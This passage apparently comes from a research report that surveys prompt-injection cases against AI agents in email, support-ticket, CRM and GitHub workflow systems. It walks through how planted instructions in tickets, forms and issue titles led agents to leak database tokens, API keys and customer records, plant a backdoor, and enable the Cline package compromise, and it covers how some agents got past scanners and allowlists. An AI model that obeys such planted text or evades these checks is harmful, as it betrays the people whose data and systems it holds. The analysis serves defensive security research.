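Reports of this kind predate the October campaign. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) described phishing emails with what may have been hidden instructions for automated security tools. This was at most an attempt against the systems that inspect mail, not against an assistant working for the recipient. Barracuda itself claimed in 2025 to have found attacks with malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. The example that followed in IDM's *Threat Spotlight*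 was a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, but readers could easily think that criminals had used it.

Counting emails with hidden text wouldn't show how common such attempts are, because most of that text may have nothing to do with injection. Microsoft (2026) had a detection rule for invisible characters that can hide instructions for AI. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that hits rose sharply on 9 February and stayed high on weekdays for three months. When Microsoft's researchers examined a sample, they found no instructions to an AI. The senders had put the characters inside words like "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognize them, and this pattern made up about 96% of the flagged volume.

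Other senders hide long stretches of innocent text to make a message look harmless to a filter. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda identified more than a million such emails. Sublime Security, another email security company, found hidden newsletters and a whole romance novel. Its engineer Luke Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" cases in one week, and added, "We did not see it work." Some of these emails do target AI systems, but the hidden text contains no commands, so it doesn't count as planted instructions.

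### What cases can show about frequency

A case report can establish that a path was open in a certain product at a certain time. EchoLeak shows that the last two factors in the exposure chain were above zero for Copilot in early 2025, since the model followed the injected instructions and the system let the result out. It doesn't show how large those factors were, because researchers look for one success and can try as often as they like. If each of 50 wordings had an independent 2% chance of working, a team that tried them all would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^50). If each had a 50% chance, success would be practically certain, but the published report could look the same.

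EchoLeak's severity scores don't indicate how many attacks took place either. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, but both scores measure how bad and how easy an attack would be.

Counts of published cases are also hard to compare over time. More reports in 2026 than in 2025 could mean that attacks are getting easier, that more researchers are looking, or that there are more products to test. The companies behind these discoveries sell security products, so they have a reason to publish successes but little reason to publish failed attempts. Catalogue entries are too vague to correct for this. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* gives a later flaw the same title as EchoLeak. That title describes only the result of an attack, so counting such entries would not give the number of injections.

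None of the email cases here is a confirmed harm, but this is only mildly reassuring because a customer would have had difficulty noticing a successful attack like EchoLeak. The employee would have seen at most a broken image in an answer that didn't mention the email, and the outgoing request went to one of Microsoft's own services. Microsoft could look for traces much more easily than its customers could, and outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's statement that there were no victims. The US agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none", but on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public.

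The campaign Barracuda reported shows that some real email contains planted instructions, which the demonstrations can't show. The report is compatible with a rate of one in a thousand messages or one in a million. A company that receives 10,000 outside emails a month would get ten with planted instructions every month at the first rate, and about one every eight years at the second. To estimate the actual rate, a mail provider would have to publish how many planted instructions it found and how many messages it searched, using the same detector throughout.

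## Case reports: ticketing and customer support systems

Companies invite strangers to send them support tickets. An employee can delete an odd email unread, but a support desk has to read tickets and act on them, so an agent that ignored every request in a ticket couldn't do the job. A customer asking for a refund and an attacker asking for another customer's order are both outsiders making requests, and they differ in whose records they ask about.

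Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) point out in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that most companies assume a clear boundary between the outsiders who file tickets and the employees who handle them with privileged access. When an employee asks an agent to summarize a ticket, the agent reads the outsider's text while holding the employee's access rights. Anything the agent then writes in the ticket thread may go back to the person who filed the ticket. This built-in reply channel could carry data to an attacker, whereas EchoLeak needed a chain of tricks with links and images to get data out of Copilot.

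Tickets also stay in the queue, so an agent may read the same one several times. Suppose ten tickets arrive each day, and a developer has an agent list the latest twenty, twice a day. Each ticket then stays on the list for two days, and the agent reads it about four times. If the model has an independent 2% chance of obeying a planted instruction at each reading, the chance that it obeys at least once is about 8% (1 − 0.98^4), though the attacker filed only one ticket. These numbers are invented, but repeated reading raises the risk in the same way for any queue that agents process.

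### The Supabase case, step by step

Supabase provides databases for app developers, and its MCP connector lets an agent query and change them. In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis showed how a support ticket could make an agent use that connector against its owner. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarizes the demonstration, in which an imagined company keeps its support tickets in the same database as its private records. One of the company's developers asks the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets.

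According to Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, customers use a public database role that can only create their own tickets and messages. Human support staff have a role that lets them read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The developer's agent connects with the "service role" key, which can run any command on any table.

| Step | Writer of the text | Reader | Permission used | Way out |
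|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A customer files a ticket with a planted instruction | The attacker | Nobody yet | Public role: create one's own ticket | None |
| 2. The developer asks for the latest tickets and the agent loads them | The attacker | The developer's agent | Service role: read any table | None yet |
| 3. The agent opens a private table of integration tokens (keys for other services) | The company | The developer's agent | Service role: read any table | None yet |
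| 4. The agent adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message | The agent | The attacker, in his own ticket | Service role to write, public role to read | The ticket thread |

The database worked correctly at each of these steps. It checked the agent's key, which was valid for every request. The flaw is the same as in Hardy's compiler, except that the attacker supplied a ticket instead of a file name. The developer's agent could leak the tokens because it had access rights meant for building the app and was also reading the support queue. The employee whose job is to read tickets could not have leaked them, even if the attacker had fooled her completely.

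The developer had a chance to stop the attack, since most programs that use MCP, including Cursor, ask for approval before each tool call, according to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). A developer who had asked for a list of tickets might well have refused after seeing a query for integration tokens. But Supabase also warns that users grow tired of approving requests, and that part of a request can be off screen.

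Read-only access would have blocked the fourth step. Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended this setting, and that it removes the attacker's way to send data out, which relied on writing to the database. He still saw an enormous risk in a read-only connection, and a second connector could provide another way to send data out.

### What Supabase disputed and what it conceded

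Supabase first responded with technical protections. In July 2025, one of its engineers wrote on the programming forum Hacker News that the company had added them a few weeks earlier. The connector now wrapped query results in a warning to the model not to follow instructions found in the data. The company also wrote tests to check that the attack didn't work on weaker models. The engineer said the published attacks no longer worked, and complained that General Analysis had neither followed Supabase's disclosure process nor answered its messages. He also called prompt injection generally unsolved, "even with added guardrails".

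That caveat matters because the failure of a known attack is weak evidence that the next one will fail. Other programmers in the discussion objected that "discouraging" a model is a strange basis for security, since they were used to rules that either work or have a bug.

Supabase went further in a September post, which says that the protections reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data. But the company maintained that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that the connector did not "bypass" the database's row-level rules, which decide which rows each user may see.

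The second objection is narrow and makes little difference to a company whose tokens end up in a stranger's ticket. General Analysis had written that the service role bypasses those rules. Supabase says the rules remain in force, but concedes that the connector was running with higher privileges in this case. So the connector's key exempted it from the rules.

Supabase built the connector for prototypes and tests, and its author at first objected to the demonstration's set-up. But he also conceded that "vibe coders" (people who have AI write most of their software) develop on the live database instead of keeping a separate one for tests. A security team would never approve this arrangement, he writes, but these developers have no security team. A tool can therefore reach production without its maker or any company having decided to put it there. McKinsey's survey of executives would probably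 miss most such use.

### The same path in larger products

Researchers have built five proofs of concept similar to the Supabase attack, all against products that big companies use. Waizel and colleagues, of the network security company Cato Networks, tested Atlassian's connector for Jira Service Management, a ticket system. Noma Labs found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, and named it ForcedLeak. Nytro's *ForcedLeak* (2025) is a repost of the Noma Labs report on a security forum. AppOmni, which sells security software, examined Now Assist, the agents inside ServiceNow's workflow platform. *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (CSO Online, April 2026) reported two findings by Capsule Security, named PipeLeak and ShareLeak.

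| Case | Entry point | Agent | Permission | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, June 2025 | Support ticket | A support engineer's assistant, connected through MCP | The engineer's rights | Internal data written into the attacker's ticket | General notice: connecting agents is the customer's choice |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce), September 2025 | Public form for sales enquiries | Agentforce, when an employee asks about the enquiry | Read customer records, show images | Email addresses sent to the researchers' server | Salesforce blocked untrusted web addresses |
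| ServiceNow, November 2025 | Instruction that reaches a low-privileged agent | Now Assist agents that can recruit one another | Rights of a more powerful agent | Data copied, records changed | AppOmni itself calls this expected behavior |
| PipeLeak (Salesforce), April 2026 | Public form for sales enquiries | Agentforce, when an employee asks about the enquiry | Read customer records, send email | Many records emailed out at once | Salesforce called the leak "configuration-specific" |
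| ShareLeak (Microsoft), April 2026 | Comment field in a SharePoint form | Agent built with Copilot Studio | Read SharePoint lists, send email | Names, addresses and phone numbers emailed out | Microsoft fixed it on its own side |

The preparation for ForcedLeak was ordinary. Noma looked for a form field with enough room for instructions and found that the description field allowed 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields allowed 40 or 80. The researchers then wrote a request that an employee might plausibly make, asking the agent to check the enquiry, answer the sender's questions and draft an email with the results. The planted text was phrased as questions, so by answering them the agent was partly following the employee's instructions. The test therefore favoured the attacker more than one in which the employee only wants a summary.

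The attack sent the data out through an image, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce let the page load images only from listed domains, but one of them had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September 2025, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The company took back the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses.

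Seven months after the disclosure, PipeLeak started from the same kind of form but sent the data by email. Claw Times, citing a VentureBeat article, says this is why the attack survived the ForcedLeak fix. The fix had blocked one way of sending data out, but the agent still followed instructions entered in a form. In ShareLeak, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the agent's behavior as suspicious but did not stop the data from leaking.

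The Atlassian demonstration most resembles the Supabase one, because data leaves through the ticket thread in both. Waizel and colleagues also found with a simple Google search that many companies' service portals are easy to locate, so an attacker doesn't need to know anyone's address. They describe a second attack, which they did not carry out. A planted instruction makes the agent comment on every open ticket with a link to a fake page, an employee clicks it, and malware is installed on the employee's machine. The first step only requires an agent that can write comments. The last is less convincing, because opening a web page doesn't normally install anything unless the attacker can also exploit a browser flaw.

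Giving each agent few rights may not be enough in ServiceNow, where agents can discover one another and pass on tasks. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* explains that an agent with few rights can pass a task to one with more. An administrator who checked each agent separately might find the one that reads tickets harmless, even though it can call on another agent that has the dangerous permission. AppOmni reports that this worked even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on, and blames default settings that group agents into teams.

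### Agents that answer without an employee

The Supabase, Atlassian and Salesforce attacks begin only after someone asks the agent a question. The shop's agent in the kettle example runs as soon as a ticket arrives, and the closest match is a 2025 demonstration by Zenity. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how Zenity rebuilt a customer-service agent that McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, a "flagship example" of the product. The researchers emailed the replica a planted instruction, and it could reply to the attacker with customer data from Salesforce. The article's author instinctively distrusts security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but found this one sobering.

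The test shows that someone could assemble the whole attack path from the product's ordinary parts, with no employee in the middle to notice anything. However, it used a replica, and the agent McKinsey ran may have had narrower permissions or extra checks.

Developers who use coding agents hardly think of tickets as outside text, because they see them as work assignments on an internal board. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that in August 2025 the security company Zenity showed that manipulated Jira tickets could make the coding agent Cursor give up API keys, the passwords that programs use. Snyk (2025), another security company, analyses the case as a flow from an untrusted input through an agent to credentials. Whether a stranger can write on the board depends on how the company creates its tickets, which the developer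 may not know.

An attacker doesn't need to submit a form to reach an agent that reads logs. A web server records the addresses that visitors request, so anyone can put text in the log by requesting an address that contains it. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) describes GrafanaGhost, a flaw that Noma Security found in the AI assistant of the monitoring software Grafana. Instructions in a web address ended up in the logs, and the assistant read them and sent business data out through image requests. Grafana's maker has since fixed the flaw. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data controls, and his account is second-hand, so the details deserve some caution. If the attack worked as he describes, a company that counted only emails and tickets as outside text would underestimate its exposure.

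### Who is responsible

In an undated notice to customers, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients "a customer-elected action" and recommends minimal access, human review of changes, and logs of what the agent does. The notice is about MCP in general and doesn't mention Cato's demonstration. Waizel and colleagues say that the risk is a pattern and not the fault of a specific vendor. They recommend a rule that blocks or flags an agent's attempts to create or edit anything, which Cato's own product can enforce.

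Atlassian has a decent technical defense because, as one participant in the Hacker News discussion pointed out, nobody can fix the confused-deputy problem from inside the connector. But the connector's maker can still decide how much authority an agent gets by default. Atlassian also released its own connector and described it as a trusted way to experiment, so it is hard to blame the risk entirely on the customer.

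Salesforce acknowledged the PipeLeak injection but said the leak depended on configuration, because customers can require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent and that the real problem is insecure defaults.

Capsule's first point is weaker here than it would be for the kettle shop. In PipeLeak, an employee has just asked the agent to look at an enquiry, so someone is there to confirm an email before it leaves the company. That would take a few seconds, and nobody would need to approve every lookup. Capsule's point about defaults is stronger, because an optional safeguard protects only the customers who know about the danger and switch it on, and those are probably not the ones most likely to be attacked successfully. Capsule is right on both points for agents that run unattended, because there is nobody to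 ask.

Unusually for a discoverer, AppOmni agrees with the vendors that its ServiceNow finding is not a bug. Its researcher Aaron Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding is alarming because the agents behaved as expected under certain default options. Companies therefore have to change the settings themselves rather than wait for a patch.

The dispute also affects vulnerability counts. Capsule's two attacks are nearly the same. In each, text entered in a form field reaches an agent with access to customer data, which then sends that data out by email. Microsoft treated the flaw in its product as a vulnerability and fixed it, and it is now listed as CVE-2026-21520. CSO Online reported that the other flaw didn't qualify for a CVE number, so a count of CVEs would include only one of the two.

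### No named victims

None of these reports names a company that lost data to an instruction planted in a ticket or form. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak, but customers could only report leaks they had noticed. The accounts of the 2026 cases also describe demonstrations by researchers.

*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes Capsule's findings as an incident with "realized harm" on the grounds that someone exploited the flaws in practice. The researchers themselves did this. An AI system wrote the entry, which names no victim.

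In June 2025, a bug in an MCP server exposed companies' data to other organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* mentions that Asana, which makes project-management software, had announced the bug in its server. The magazine describes this as a bug, not an attack, so the exposure did not require prompt injection. A company that connects agents to its ticket system also takes on the risk of such bugs.

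A successful attack through a ticket should be easier to find afterwards than one like EchoLeak, at least when the data leaves through the ticket's thread. The company's own database then stores the planted instruction and the stolen records together, unless somebody deletes them. Noma advised Salesforce customers to search their existing enquiries for suspicious submissions.

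## Case reports and code analysis: repositories and build pipelines

An issue on GitHub, the code-hosting service, resembles a support ticket that everyone can read. Anyone with an account can open one on a public repository (a project's store of code) to report a bug or request a feature, and can propose changes to the code through a pull request. Agents now sort issues, write fixes and review pull requests. Their mistakes can spread further than those of a support agent, because other people install the software built from the repository. Vulnerable set-ups are also easier to count, because researchers can search thousands of public repositories' automation files for vulnerabilities, while companies keep their support agents' settings private.

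### How an issue reaches an agent

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for automating work on a repository. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs. Maintainers put a workflow file in the repository that names an event and the jobs to run when it happens. GitHub then runs those jobs on a machine called a runner. Each step of a job either runs a command or calls an "action", a published, reusable component. A build pipeline is a chain of such jobs that tests, packages and publishes the code. In an agentic workflow, one step starts an agent, often through an action from the model's maker, such as Anthropic's claude-code-action or OpenAI's codex-action.

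Suppose a GitHub workflow uses an AI agent to label new issues. When a stranger opens an issue, the job starts. The workflow file contains a prompt with placeholders for the issue's title and body, which GitHub fills in before the agent runs. The agent therefore receives the stranger's text and the maintainers' instructions as a single input. It works with the job's token, which lets it change the repository within the limits the maintainers chose. The runner may also hold secrets, such as the API key for the model.

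### When a person starts the agent

The earliest of the GitHub cases involved a connector rather than a workflow. Invariant Labs, a security company, published it in May 2025, and it is Willison's example of a connector with all three ingredients for data theft. The researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones, and connected Claude's desktop application to it through GitHub's MCP server. They asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository, one of which contained a planted instruction. The agent read from the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the account owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

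The user could have refused a tool call, as in the Supabase case. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, although it gives no figure. A patch to GitHub's server wouldn't have solved the problem, for the same reason as with Atlassian's connector. The researchers suggest limiting an agent to one repository per session, which their own product can enforce. The rule would have blocked this leak, but it would also hinder anyone whose work spans two repositories.

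Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes an August 2025 demonstration in which GitHub's Copilot coding agent planted a backdoor. The agent works on issues that a maintainer assigns to it and delivers the result as a pull request. The researchers wrote an issue requesting Spanish and French versions of a small web application of their own. They included text that GitHub's page didn't display but the model received, which had the agent run a script while it installed a translation package. Its pull request added the two languages and also replaced one of the application's components with a doctored copy. Once deployed, the application would run any command the attacker sent it.

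Copilot worked behind a firewall with a list of permitted sites, but the list included GitHub's own file server, where anyone, including an attacker, can store a script. EchoLeak similarly got data out through a permitted Microsoft service.

This attack works on a real project only if a maintainer assigns the issue and then merges the pull request. The researchers put the change in a lock file, a long machine-written list of exact component versions, because they believe programmers rarely review such files. That sounds right, but they didn't test the change on an unsuspecting reviewer, so the demonstration doesn't show how often one would catch it.

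### When the issue itself starts the agent

In 2025 the security company Aikido described a group of flaws, which it named PromptPwnd, in pipelines that pass outsiders' text to an agent. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman lists Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference among the tools involved. He reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies had vulnerable set-ups, though not necessarily that they were attacked. Google's repository for Gemini CLI was also vulnerable, and Google patched it within four days.

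According to CyberScoop, Claude Code and Codex require write permission by default, which should keep strangers out. But Aikido published settings that it says can override this. Daelman wrote that an attacker who can trigger a workflow with Claude's setting can almost always leak a privileged token, even if the agent fetches the attacker's text with its own tools instead of receiving it in the prompt.

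In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three vendors' agents under the name "Comment and Control". ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his post. In all three cases, the stolen credentials left through GitHub itself, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them.

The simplest target was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title into its prompt. Guan wrote a title instructing the agent to print the runner's settings, and the agent posted them, including an API key and a repository token, as a "security finding". With Google's Gemini CLI Action, an issue and a few follow-up comments were enough to make the agent post its API key publicly.

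Copilot was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections around the model. GitHub removed credentials from the environment in which the agent runs commands, scanned the agent's changes for secrets and restricted its network access. But other processes on the same machine still held the credentials, and the scanner didn't recognize them in encoded form. The agent sent the encoded credentials out in a pull request, a route GitHub could hardly have blocked because the agent's job is to send code to GitHub.

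Here too, a maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan hid the instruction in an HTML comment. This is surprising because Trail of Bits found in 2025 that GitHub removed such comments before the text reached Copilot. GitHub may have changed this since, or the agent may have fetched the raw issue itself.

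The vendors made small fixes and left most of the design unchanged. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid Guan $100 and blocked the one command he had used, though he points out that another command gives the same information. It told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the prompt, but the agent kept all its tools. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan objected, it reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem an architectural limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Counts of CVEs would therefore not include these three attacks or PipeLeak.

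Guan's post doesn't show how many repositories are vulnerable to these attacks. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on a pull request from a fork, which is an outsider's own copy of the repository. The attack on Anthropic's reviewer therefore works for an outsider only where the maintainers have overridden that default, which Guan says some have done. An issue doesn't come from a fork, so the default doesn't protect against the kind of attack he used on Gemini.

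### Clinejection: from an issue title to a published package

All the cases so far are proofs of concept, but the next one involves a real project, an unknown attacker and people who installed software they hadn't asked for.

Cline is an open-source coding agent, available as an extension for code editors, with 5 million installs by the company's count, and as a command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude answered new issues. They let any GitHub user trigger it and let the agent run shell commands. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026), explains what an outsider could do with this.

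The danger came from a cache of downloaded components that all of the repository's main workflows share. The workflow otherwise looked fairly harmless. Its token could read the code and edit issues, and the only secret it could access directly was the key for Claude.

1. An outsider opens an issue with a planted instruction in the title, and the agent runs a program that the outsider wrote.
2. The program fills the cache with junk. Above 10 GB, GitHub starts deleting the entries that workflows have used least recently.
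3. The program stores doctored components under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow will look for.
4. The release workflow runs during the night, loads the doctored components and gives up the credentials for publishing Cline.

The model has to fail only at the first step, and the rest is a conventional attack on a build pipeline. That attack had also just become easier, because in November 2025 GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day. The credentials for nightly releases could also publish ordinary releases, so the attacker would not have been limited to test versions.

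Khan tried the first step on his own copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5. The agent ran his program in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he says he did no overt tests on Cline's own repository. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent three more messages over the next five weeks, but got no useful reply. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour after he published his findings on 9 February. The path had been open for 50 days, 39 of them after his report.

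Cline then tried to replace its publishing credentials. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), staff deleted the wrong npm token, and the page they used to check showed no active tokens. On 10 February someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which answered that it had revoked everything. On 17 February an unknown person used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

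That version differed from the previous one only by a line that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a report by the security company StepSecurity, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Build machines download packages automatically, so probably fewer people were affected. The editor extension, which has far more users, was untouched.

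Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install on someone's machine because it runs a permanent background service with access to files and commands. But Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, since the installation didn't set up or start that service. Plate's reading is more convincing because it fits the single line that the attacker added, and Likhith describes what an attacker could do with OpenClaw without reporting that anyone did it. Rizwan also says that no user data was accessed. Cline has an interest in saying so, but Endor Labs is an outside observer.

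The harm was light, but it is confirmed. A stranger published software in Cline's name, and users got a program they had not chosen. It is less certain that prompt injection made this possible.

The best evidence for that is in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue, opened on Cline's repository on 28 January, with a planted instruction in the title. The account's name imitated that of GitHub's own automation, and the wording followed Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public repository. The issue was open for about five minutes, but the same account opened and closed several more over the next three days. Khan had noticed failures in Cline's nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of a cache-tampering tool he had written.

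The planted instruction came first, then the tampered cache, then the release with a stolen token, which is the order the attack would require. But the attacker's scripts are gone, and none of these accounts includes a record of the token leaving the runner. Khan only presumes that the publisher had exploited the same flaw. Bargury is highly confident that one person did it all, based on an investigation he carried out with an AI tool. The official advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through an issue but does not state that this one did. Injection is still by far the most likely explanation, and none of the email or ticket cases comes as close to a real loss.

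Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point, partly because the same account had tested a different kind of flaw in a repository of the software company New Relic. If so, Cline was lucky, because Khan's anonymous correspondent also claimed to have credentials for one of the two marketplaces that carry the editor extension. The section on searches for planted instructions covers a real attack on another project, Google's gemini-cli repository.

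### Tracing a stranger's words through a workflow

Khan found Cline's mistake because he went looking for it. To find out how common such mistakes are, Wang and colleagues wrote TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, an established method of finding security flaws. The program marks as "tainted" any data that an outsider can write, tracks where that data goes, and reports a problem if it reaches a place where it can do damage.

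TaintAWI first turns each workflow into a graph, in which arrows connect every value to the places that use it. It then marks the titles, bodies and comments of issues and pull requests, along with branch names and commit messages. If marked text reaches the prompt of an AI action, the program also marks the action's output, on the assumption that the outsider may have influenced what the model wrote. This gives two patterns:

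- **Prompt-to-agent:** outside text → prompt of an agent that has tools
- **Prompt-to-script:** outside text → prompt → the model's output → a later command that changes something

Finally, TaintAWI discards every path with an effective check on who can use it, such as a list of permitted users or a label that only maintainers can add. An instruction telling the model to ignore injections doesn't count as a check, because the model reads it together with the attacker's text.

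Wang and colleagues illustrate both patterns with a workflow from OpenAI's own repository for Codex, its coding agent. When someone opens an issue, the first job calls codex-action with the title and body in the prompt and asks for a list of suitable labels. A setting lets any user trigger it. This is the prompt-to-agent path, since a stranger's text reaches an agent that may have tools on the runner. The first job then passes the agent's final message to a second job, where a script reads the list and attaches each label to the issue. This is the prompt-to-script path. Removing the agent's tools would close the first path but not the second, because the script acts on whatever the agent writes.

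In the paper's simplified version, the second path leads at worst to wrong labels. The script takes the issue's number from GitHub, so the agent can't make it label a different issue. Google's example workflow for Gemini instead took the number from the model's answer, so an instruction planted in one issue could change the labels on another. Google corrected the example after the researchers reported the flaw, but more than 100 workflows had adopted the original or a close variant.

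A template from GitHub has a model summarize each new issue and posts the summary as a comment. Its script pasted the model's answer, between quotation marks, straight into a shell command. If the answer itself contained a quotation mark, the quoted part ended there and the runner could execute the rest as a command. An outsider who could influence the summary might therefore run commands on the runner.

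This second half of the attack has the same structure as SQL injection, and the same remedy works. In late February 2026 GitHub changed the template so that the model's answer reaches the command separately, as data. A model that follows a planted instruction can still write a misleading summary, but it can't start a program that way. Projects that had copied the old template didn't get the fix, and 93 of the flaws TaintAWI reported were in such copies.

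### What the 3.7% counts

TaintAWI examined 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories and reported 519 suspected flaws. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand and judged 496 exploitable, which is 3.7% of the workflows. Other people had already reported 153 of these, but the maintainers had not fixed them. The remaining 343 were previously unknown.

The sample is close to a census of public workflows that use AI-assisted actions. Wang and colleagues began with the 1,027 entries in the "AI-assisted" category of GitHub's marketplace, added eight actions they found by keyword, and searched GitHub for workflow files that call any of them, leaving out forks. The search misses private repositories and workflows that start an agent with a typed command instead of an action. A workflow file in a forgotten hobby project counts as much as one in OpenAI's repository, which has 75,000 stars (GitHub's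 equivalent of bookmarks). The 3.7% is therefore a share of files, and the share of runs could be quite different.

"Exploitable under our threat model" means that an outsider with an ordinary account can get text into the prompt, that no effective check prevents this, and that the path leads to an agent with tools or to a script that changes something. It doesn't mean that anyone has carried out the attack. The label covers the steps in the exposure chain for reading outside text and having usable permissions, but not the chance that the model will follow injected instructions, because TaintAWI treats the output as attacker-controlled whenever the prompt contains the attacker's text. Measuring that chance requires controlled tests, such as GitInject.

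A workflow can also count as exploitable even if it doesn't work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that missing secrets, failed runs or a project's own rules may make some of the attacks difficult in practice. They gave priority to 187 of the 343 new flaws, in repositories that had at least one star or one successful run of the workflow. This suggests that the other 156 were in repositories with neither, which are hardly production systems. The researchers were able to report 85 flaws privately and received 26 responses, in 24 of which the maintainers accepted or fixed the flaw. Most of the 496 have therefore been assessed only by the researchers themselves.

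The consequences vary. In 391 cases the attacker could change something on GitHub, which may be as minor as a label or a comment. In 307 the attacker could influence a shell command or another tool, though not always choose the command. But a workflow's own permissions don't reliably show how much damage an attack can do. Cline's workflow could only read code and edit issues, yet an attacker probably used it to reach the publishing credentials.

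Most of the flaws don't involve an agent in the strict sense either. GitHub's ai-inference action, which accounts for 393 of the 496, sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, without giving the model any tools. Wang and colleagues still call these workflows agentic. Only 103 of the flaws, equivalent to 0.8% of the sampled workflows, follow the prompt-to-agent pattern (26 follow both patterns). This smaller figure is more relevant to a company that wants to know whether its coding agent is exposed. The other flaws are still worth fixing, since a script can do as much damage as an agent.

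Individual actions also vary enormously around the average. This table shows the shares for five widely used actions, calculated from the counts that Wang and colleagues give.

| Action | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share | Can it restrict who triggers it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference (GitHub) | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| run-gemini-cli (Google) | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| claude-code-base-action (Anthropic) | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
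| codex-action (OpenAI) | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions that the researchers could analyse let maintainers control who may trigger them, but the problem is smaller than this suggests. Of the 1,033 actions, 301 do not use a language model. The two actions in the table that have such controls are also among the most popular, and together they appear in 43% of the workflows.

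The controls may not explain the whole difference between 49% and 0.2%, because many of the ai-inference workflows are copies of one faulty template. But other figures from the study also suggest that the controls matter. Before accounting for any checks, TaintAWI found 881 workflows with a path from outside text to a prompt or script. Effective checks blocked 362 of these paths. The action's own controls helped block 335 of the 362, while only 56 had a check added by the workflow's maintainers (29 had both). Most maintainers apparently rely on whatever protection the action provides.

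That protection fails when maintainers switch it off, as Cline's did. Claude-code-action's 0.2% rate still amounted to 13 exploitable workflows. Two of these were in the well-known research projects nnU-Net, which analyses medical images, and xtuner, a tool for training language models. Both projects fixed their flaws, which received CVE numbers.

The study is a snapshot from the spring of 2026, so it can't show whether the problem is growing. But GitHub keeps the history of every file, and researchers could use it to find out when each of these paths opened and how long it stayed open.

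The true share is probably higher than 3.7%. The researchers checked 400 reports that other scanning tools had made and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real flaws, or about 3%. There were at least 2,000 such reports, and up to about 5,800 if the tools' reports rarely overlapped. At the same rate, TaintAWI would have missed between 65 and 190 flaws, which would raise the share to between 4% and 5%.

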